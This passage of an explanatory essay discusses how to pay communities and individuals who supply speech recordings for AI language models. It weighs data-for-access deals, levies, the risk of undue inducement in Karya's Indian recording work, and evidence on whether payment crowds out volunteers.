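Lewis-Jong told Cullen that not every dataset owner wants money. Some want to know what a company will do with the data, and others will supply it free if they can use the resulting model free. Exchanging data for access can be very efficient, because each additional user costs the developer little. It can also reach more people than any realistic cash payment could. Karya says that more than 400 native speakers helped build the first complete language systems in Bhili, an Indian language, and that its ten million speakers can now get farming advice in it.

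Other forms of compensation suit fewer groups. Computing time helps a community that wants to train its own model and has the engineers to do it. Co-authorship helped some of Masakhane's volunteers build careers, but it doesn't help a farmer who needs money for food. NOODL lets a data provider ask for any of these, but that flexibility makes it hard to tell whether the provider got a fair deal.

One safeguard is to write a cash value beside each promise. If a company offers free access worth $20,000 a year and later closes the service, the community knows what it is owed.

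### Are the sums too small to bother with?

Any of these payments soon becomes trivial when divided among everyone concerned. Suppose a speech product earns $1 million a year from a dialect with 10,000 speakers, and the developer pays a 1.5% levy on that amount. The community gets $15,000, or $1.50 a person, which could be less than the cost of sending each payment.

This is a good objection to dividing a levy among individuals, but not to the levy itself, because the same $15,000 could pay a part-time transcriber or keep an archive running. The objection is harder to judge for royalties. Karya's $29 equaled nearly six hours' pay at its basic rate, which most people would be glad to have, though it would mean much less to a contributor in a rich country.

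The small sums that contributors are likely to receive from a share of future income are a strong reason to pay them properly for their time at the start. A project that offers low wages and a share of future income transfers its business risk to the people least able to bear it.

### Does money pressure poor people into taking part?

Research ethicists worry about undue inducement, in which an offer is so attractive that people ignore risks they would otherwise take seriously. Exploitation usually involves paying too little, so cutting wages to avoid undue inducement may exploit people instead.

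The worry is somewhat justified in Karya's case. Kanakaraj, a student whom *Time* interviewed, could earn more in an hour of recording than in a day of farm labour. Other workers had heavy medical debts. People in these positions will find it hard to turn the work down.

An offer can be hard to refuse simply because it is good. The concern is whether money makes people worse at judging risk, which Scott Halpern and colleagues tested in two real American medical trials in 2021. In a trial on giving up smoking, they offered people nothing, $200 or $500 to take part. Enrolment rose from about 22% with no payment to about 47% with $500, but they found no evidence that payment made people less sensitive to the risks or that it mainly drew in the poor. In the other trial, on walking in hospital, payment did not clearly raise enrolment.

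This is only moderately reassuring, because American patients' circumstances differ from those of Indian villagers in debt. Reading sentences aloud is much safer than most medical research. The serious risks come from later uses of the recordings, which contributors may not foresee. Villagers who spoke to *Time* had a limited understanding of AI, and Karya found it worked best to tell them they were "teaching the computer to speak Kannada". This explanation doesn't mention that a company might use the recordings to clone voices. Lower pay would not correct this, but a better explanation and a real right to withdraw might.

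High pay can also attract people who need it less. When Karya opened its app to anyone, the first hundred people to sign up were all men from a dominant caste, because news of good work spreads among people with connections. Karya now recruits through local non-profits, which give access codes to the people who need the money most. Recruiting this way also makes the recordings more varied.

### Does payment drive volunteers away?

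In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared Britain's unpaid blood donors with America's partly commercial system. He argued that paying for blood discourages people who want to give it freely and attracts people with a reason to hide illnesses. If he was right, a project that started paying could lose volunteers like those who made Common Voice and Te Hiku's campaign possible.

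Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson tested the first claim in Sweden in 2008 by inviting people to become blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed when offered nothing, but only 30% agreed when offered about $7. When women could choose to give the $7 to charity, 53% agreed. Payment had no significant effect on men. The experiment had fewer than 300 participants, and it measured willingness to take the health check for new donors, not blood given.

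Larger studies of actual donation have mostly found the opposite. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field evidence on 19 different rewards in *Science* in 2013 and found that 18 increased donations. Many of the rewards were gift cards, T-shirts or time off work, which may feel less like a wage than cash does. A meta-analysis by Claudia Niza and colleagues the same year pooled fewer studies and found no clear effect of financial incentives in either direction.

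Together, these studies suggest that payment can discourage some people but rarely reduces total contributions. Titmuss's argument is probably even weaker for speech recordings than for blood. A blood donor helps a patient, while a voice donor may mostly help a company's shareholders, and volunteers who learn this may resent having worked for nothing. Payment and goodwill are also compatible in practice. The Speech Accessibility Project pays its contributors, and most of those it interviewed still talked about helping others.

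Given the Swedish result, a project can still take the inexpensive precaution of paying everyone a proper rate and letting those who would rather volunteer donate their pay to a language school, a patient organisation or the community's own archive. It should ask each person privately, because a villager who needs the money may find it hard to keep it in front of the neighbours.
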